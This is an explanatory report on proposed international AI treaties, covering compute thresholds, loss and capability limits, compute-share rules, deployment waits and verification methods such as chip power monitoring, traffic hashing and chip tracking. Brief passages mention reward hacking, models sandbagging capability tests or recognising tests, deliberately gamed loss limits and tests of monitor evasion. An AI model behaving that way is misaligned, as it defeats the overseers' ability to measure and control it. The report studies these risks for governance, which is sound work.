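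Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules for training runs that use large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks preparation could reduce the difficulties to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed. To prepare, states would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But inspectors got wider access only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, and an AI treaty might not survive a failure of that size.

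### Chemical and biological weapons

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. The chemical regime fits better in some respects because chemicals, like AI, have many ordinary uses throughout the economy. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the accused state cannot refuse. Syria nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013, while Russia protected it in the Security Council.

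Biological weapons control is a discouraging precedent for AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, so it is hard to tell from the equipment what it is being used for. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union was a member but ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors.

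Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology. The data centres are easy to spot, but they mix permitted and forbidden work. If dangerous models eventually needed only a few ordinary chips, AI would be much closer to biotechnology, and the nuclear precedent would be little help.

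## What an AI treaty would limit, and how the limit would be measured

An AI treaty has to limit something that rises with a model's danger, because nobody can measure the danger itself in the way that inspectors measure enriched uranium. Most proposals limit training computation. Developers can estimate it before a training run begins, so a treaty can forbid the run before a dangerous model exists. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year, and in late 2026 several researchers and companies suggested other measures.

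### A draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has written an unusually complete draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Their draft sorts new training runs by size:

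- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, accept monitoring and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban on post-training starts at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so companies could keep running their existing models but could not improve them much.

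These limits are low. Training the model described earlier, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, would take six times the computation the main limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, also exceeded that limit, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

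The draft also includes rules meant to close some loopholes. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft counts either the total operations or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning. Regulators would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, because otherwise a developer could stay under the limit by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

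An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes the approval process in more detail. A government would report each medium-sized run in advance, hand over the training code and give the treaty's agency supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend this deadline. The agency could also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the copies showed worrying abilities. The governing council could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

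The two versions differ most over who decides. In the earlier one, a council of 15 states settles most questions by majority. In the November 2025 version, the council starts with only the United States and China. Both must agree to every new measure, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects who holds power and can change the rules faster. That is true when the two governments agree, but if they disagree, either one could block a reduction in the limits.

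The most contentious part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that this is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computation alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. Some of that improvement is gradual, but some is sudden. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design alone cut the computation required 7.2-fold. Researchers might also find an approach that needs so few specialised chips that a computation limit would barely affect it. The draft would still allow work on AI for particular applications. Separating that work from restricted research would be much harder than counting operations, and Scher and colleagues admit that even their definition of AI may be too broad.

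They don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. But Scher and colleagues wrote that if restrictions came after a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and plays some part in over 90 per cent. That is well short of full automation, but a treaty signed now would probably need rules about how developers may use their existing models.

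### Milder limits

Existing laws use training-compute thresholds to decide who has extra duties, not what to ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A former US rule on AI exports set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many far behind the frontier. The models just below the threshold also become more capable.

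In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a ban on AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the benefits are large. He does want to slow frontier development so that safety work can keep up, which he and others call "pacing". Most of the alternatives to a computation threshold come from the debate over pacing. They were meant mainly for companies or national laws, but a treaty could adopt the same measures.

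### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean that developers need less training computation for the same level of capability, whether because of better algorithms or better data. If the computation needed falls by a factor r each year, a capability that needs C today will fit under a threshold T after this many years:

years = log(C / T) / log(r)

Estimates of r vary widely. Scher and colleagues use three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about six, and an online post from the same month, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, puts it at about 60. The table shows how long the draft's two thresholds would hold back a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP.

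| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The sixtyfold estimate measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The first model often uses more compute than necessary, and critics objected that a few very inefficient models had inflated the estimate. The post's author replied that at capability levels without those models, the compute needed still fell roughly 16- to 26-fold a year. At those rates the 10²⁴ limit would last between 1.4 and 1.7 years. This kind of catch-up rate is arguably the right one for a treaty, since the limit fails as soon as somebody can reproduce a known dangerous capability with less compute than the limit allows.

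If the compute needed to achieve a given result falls sixfold a year, the draft treaty is already much weaker than when Scher and colleagues published it. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at publication, more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

The treaty's council could lower the limit every year to compensate. To hold capability constant for three years at the sixfold rate, it would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the draft currently lets anyone use without permission. The lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because the draft leaves groups of chips unmonitored if they are no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need four years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so nobody is likely to break the current limit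 that way, but they could complete 4.6 × 10²¹ in a week.

This is the best argument for the draft's research restrictions. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, even ordinary consumer computers, which they don't want governments to monitor, would eventually become dangerous. The restrictions would presumably slow algorithmic progress, so the table is too pessimistic about a treaty that enforced them well, though it is a reasonable guide to a treaty that limited only computation.

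Training computation has also become a worse guide to which models are at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A 10²⁶ threshold would have missed most of the company's models that year. Outside estimates of training computation had typically been too high, so regulators can't rely on them to tell who has crossed a threshold. Newer models also don't always use more computation than older ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less pre-training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

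### Pre-training loss

One way round the erosion is to measure the model itself. Pre-training loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N, with n = N

A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

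Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct token rises only from 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

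He proposes that developers agree on a loss they will not go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

A limit on loss would suit a treaty because better pre-training algorithms would not weaken it. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a sixth of the computation would still reach the forbidden loss.

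Comparing companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another splits the same text into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, but the first appears better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes fixes this. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a measure of this kind, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the reactions. Microsoft could already report a comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its own models, because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Other developers would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

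Kaplan's main objection is that loss ignores post-training. He compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

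A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz adds that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly.

Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. He also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, the same improvement in loss will bring a larger gain in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would become more permissive.

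Kaplan thinks a limit on pre-training could even make models less safe if developers compensated with more reinforcement learning, because faulty scoring in that training can encourage reward hacking. In Anthropic's recent tests, the models with more pre-training showed less misaligned behaviour. The small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 on an automated measure where lower is better, and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models' greater awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

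A developer could also raise its model's measured loss without making the model much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily spot that, but they might miss subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and algorithms, and give the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating when a company has a legitimate reason to train its models for something other than predicting the next token.

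Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call overhang. Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit ended or a company broke it, progress could then jump most of the way back to where it would otherwise have been. In the meantime, somebody could steal the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, since even a temporary delay gives more time and a weak standard can be improved. But they think it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to stop the most important step.

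### Capability indexes

Kaplan would rather include a measure of what finished models can do. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark works poorly because models soon get nearly everything on it right. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. If models A and B have taken one test and models B and C another, researchers can use B's results to compare A with C.

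A capabilities index captures gains from post-training, which a limit on loss would miss, but it is less precise than a treaty would need. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts the highest score by September 2026 at 166, for GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, Gemini's uncertainty range covers almost six months of progress, so a developer whose model scored slightly above a limit could plausibly blame measurement error.

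A general score can also hide the particular ability that matters, since a model could stay below the limit overall while being exceptionally good at hacking or AI research. GPT-6 Astra, for example, led the index and the mathematics benchmarks, but not those for software engineering.

A cap on scores would make developers want low scores instead of the high ones they want now. They could put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities during the test, or train it to do badly on the kinds of question the test contains. A model that recognised the test might also underperform without such training. A model can't be scored until it exists, so by the time it was found to exceed the cap, its weights could be copied. A limit on training computation is better suited to stopping a training run in advance, and an index is better suited to deciding what a developer may do with the resulting model.

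Kaplan wants to combine an index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. Each addition covers something the index misses, but treaty members would then have to agree on several contestable measurements instead of one.

### Shares of computation

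*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its computation that a company uses to make AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or to work on safety. In one of the paper's examples, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's computation without the limit and 20 per cent with it.

The company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, who started the job and what it was for. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor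 would check them.

Deciding what counts as capabilities work is the hard part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend including too much rather than too little, since calling harmless work "capabilities" does less damage than calling capabilities work harmless. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but the company would have no reason to shift computation towards safety. The share now used for safety is small. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research computation for safety.

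Companies could cheat by mislabelling research or by running it on somebody else's chips. They could also train new models on outputs that existing models had produced for customers, so Dean and Larsen count the computation used to produce such training data as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could withstand serious cheating, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

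A company could comply with the limit and still return to its original amount of capabilities research, because the limit applies to the share of computing power spent on that research, not the total. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces the research 3.3-fold. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, it would be back to the original amount in about 21 months, and it would also have better algorithms by then. A treaty could prevent this by also capping the total.

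A company that gives up a large share of its computation might also lose less ground than one would expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computation than the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. That makes the limit easier for companies to accept, but it is also a reason to doubt that a modest cut would achieve much.

### Waiting before using a new model

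The last kind of limit applies when AI starts to speed up its own development. In November 2026 Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Delaying only the public release does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

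In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that, once AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, six waits would total 360 to 540 days, which is more useful but still not long if the safety problems take years to solve.

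The case for a wait is stronger if model generations become very short. When a new model takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 8 per cent. If AI shortened development to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle's length. The rule therefore has little effect on today's pace and mainly limits runaway acceleration.

Its terms leave much to the company's judgment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that no outsider can check the dates, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what is exempt as safety work. A developer might also claim that a new model doesn't advance the frontier, or use an unfinished version before training officially ends. A treaty would have to define these terms, and could start the clock when a model passes a set score instead of when the company declares it finished.

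Even a perfectly enforced waiting period limits only how often a developer can use a new model to build the next one. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, but each could be as large an advance as the developer can manage.

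## How compliance with an AI treaty would be checked

A limit on AI training does little good unless each country can tell whether the others are complying. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that computation, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no physical trace for an inspector to measure later. Inspectors therefore have to monitor chips while they are running, or get records that the operator can't fake. Occasional visits may also come too late, because nobody can calculate how long a country would need to build a dangerous model.

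Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking compliance into three tasks: making sure that chips in monitored sites are used within the rules, bringing newly made chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to the monitored sites. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles.

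### Chips in monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared data centres and keep them under continuous verification. Operators would declare what their chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres already have security cameras. Inspectors and cameras can confirm that nobody removes a chip or tampers with the equipment, but cameras can't show what a chip is computing.

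The electric current that a chip draws reveals more, because training a model produces a different pattern from running one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200, a recent Nvidia AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to permitted work, which meant answering requests or standing idle, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

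Two earlier studies instead trained detectors on labelled examples of AI training and other work. Those detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but caught as little as 43 per cent of training disguised in ways the examples had not covered. Kimpson's method does not require guessing the disguises in advance, but it does need a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the recording is corrupted, the method can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the detector by running a known training job, but this exposes only some of the possible faults.

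Kimpson tested the detector on a single chip and a small model, against an operator who didn't adapt to it. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Smaller runs might then escape notice.

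Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's network connections. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data says. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks will find at least one false record is:

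1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in 1,000. The number of checks doesn't grow with the amount of traffic, which helps at a large data centre. But if only one record in a million were false, the same number of checks would miss the misreporting 99.7 per cent of the time.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The operator can see everything the inspectors receive. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden training out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't directly prevent the training. The site would still need physical security.

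Inspectors can check a declaration in detail by repeating parts of the training run it describes. To make this possible, the developer would keep a record of each run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and the more they tolerate, the weaker the check becomes.

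Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose building the checks into the chips, so that the chips would prevent violations instead of only detecting them. A secure processor would monitor the data going in and out of each chip and block forbidden work, such as a training run above the limit. Treaty members could jointly update the rules, and a chip would disable itself if somebody tampered with it.

Building the mechanism into new chips would also be slow, because those chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led review by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Countries would also struggle to prove that the mechanism had no secret second purpose, because nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip can use older manufacturing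 methods, which rival countries could inspect or carry out together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires operators to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored sites manageable largely because an operator can shut down a whole site by cutting its power from one point. This fallback would be very expensive because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026).

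### Tracking new chips

New AI chips are unusually easy to count because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the known ones.

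Tracking chips after they leave the factory is harder. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method, in which employees watch a production run and accompany the sealed crates to their destination. This is expensive and open to abuse, especially with millions of chips.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling went undetected. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

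Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessed five kinds of location check for these controls. Tavenner reports that only two met their standards for security and accuracy: physical inspections, and timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km of the server. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have caused the delay. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop people from faking a chip's location.

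The proposed US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 30 November it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its own tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips make up about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

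A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Tracking also wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip unless the chip needed a renewable licence to run.

### Finding hidden data centres

Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and those it has located house 15 per cent of the chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect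 investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In one study, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-class chips. The table shows how data centres become harder to detect below that size, and how long each facility would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at half their maximum speed.

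| H100-class chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual on a building of this size | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 7 to 8 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years |

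The draft allows at most 16 such chips outside monitored sites, so inspectors would have to find facilities more than 600 times smaller than the ones satellites reliably detect. A hidden site with 1,000 chips might look like any other commercial building and could break the training ban in just over three weeks.

Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is conspicuous, but a factory or cryptocurrency mine can also produce one. A load of 100 kilowatts is typical of a mid-size business, and the United States alone has millions of those. Random inspections would achieve little. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kilowatts, so inspectors who visited 1,000 a year might have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching a particular one that year, even if it was on their list.

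Supplier records and employees may be better sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Employees might also report a secret project, much as an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme. Both methods would be less likely to reveal a small site, which has fewer employees and suppliers. An operator who actively concealed a site could defeat several of these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

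As better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, a treaty has to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites will fail first, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and can be hidden among a larger number of ordinary buildings. Monitoring and tracking deal with individual chips that inspectors already know about, so covering smaller groups makes these methods more expensive but doesn't stop them from working.

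If tracking kept all new chips in monitored sites, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, and inspectors would mainly have to find those that existed when the treaty began. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find.

### What is ready and what needs development

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They judged that countries could already verify some simpler agreements, such as pooling chips for a shared project. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify after five years.

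They are optimistic mostly about data centres that inspectors know about. They rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones, so their conclusion is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's worry about hidden sites.

Some preparation for these checks has begun. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification equipment, is testing a system for rerunning declared work on a rack of H200 chips. It also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This kind of trial is probably more informative,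 because verification equipment has to withstand governments that want to cheat. Both projects involve racks of chips, whereas a large data centre may hold 100,000 chips.

The field of AI treaty verification is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 participants found that the field was short of money and skilled staff, and that almost nobody in China was working on AI treaties. In a sign of change, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* in November 2026. They conclude that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

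### Secrets and military sites

Cryptography can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. As Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, and the other can still be certain that the right program and data were used. The result might simply be that a training run stayed below the limit.

Some leading AI chips already have features for this kind of private computation. Harack and colleagues propose combining these features, or hashes of network traffic, with a neutral data centre that the treaty's members would build and guard together. Inspectors' programs would examine the data there without showing it to anyone. This would protect secrets well if it worked, but the data centre would hold information that intelligence agencies wanted. Harack and colleagues call for more research on whether private computation can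 resist extremely sophisticated attacks, and Cankaya warns that the checking equipment must not give attackers new ways in.

Inspectors who visit a military data centre would see the building itself, which cryptography can't hide. Barnett expects that countries may have many AI chips in such centres and refuse to have them tracked. A treaty could exempt those sites, but one exempt site with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in less than three days. Other countries would also need some assurance that a military base with no declared chips had none.

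Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. They also suggest studying data centres built in containers, which a military could move to secret locations while monitoring continued. Barnett proposes relying partly on satellite images, power infrastructure and purchase records. These methods are less intrusive but work badly for small sites.

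Barnett is somewhat encouraged by the US–Soviet inspection treaties and thinks leaders might accept similar inspections if they believed the alternative was catastrophe. But the draft AI treaty calls for continuous verification inside data centres rather than the occasional visits New START allowed.

### Models that nobody can prove they have deleted

All these checks become much harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at the institute that wrote the draft treaty, argues that a country could delete such a model and still be unable to prove that it had done so. Training normally creates many copies of the weights, on different chips and in saved versions, and somebody could have taken one before inspectors arrived. The largest openly available models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

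Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The draft leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could just about hold a one-terabyte model. To find a hidden copy, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips and check which models people were running as well as training. A hidden copy would keep its value under a treaty that froze development, because nobody else could legally build a better one.

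Barnett infers that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before a model is trained exactly what it will be able to do. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. A refusal to accept inspectors is easier to reverse, since a government can change its mind.

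Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and develop monitoring equipment now, even if they never decide to restrict AI. This is a good argument for preparation because it doesn't depend on predicting when the danger will arrive. It is less useful for deciding when to impose restrictions, since the same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether governments are acting too early or too late.

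The preparations may also have greater downsides than Barnett suggests. One recommendation is to sell fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track but give those companies more power over everyone who depends on AI.

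## Why states and companies would join, cheat or refuse

Inspectors can only check compliance with an agreement that governments have signed. Whether a government signs depends a good deal on how it expects the AI race to end if nobody slows down.

### A winnable race and a dangerous one

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing to build the most advanced AI. In this invented example, each pair of numbers gives the value of an outcome to country A and then to country B. If both think somebody can win the race safely, the values might be:

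| Winnable race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing: it gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would help both countries, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it.

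Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, brings a 20 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system, which would cost each country 20 points. That takes an expected 4 points from both countries whenever anybody races:
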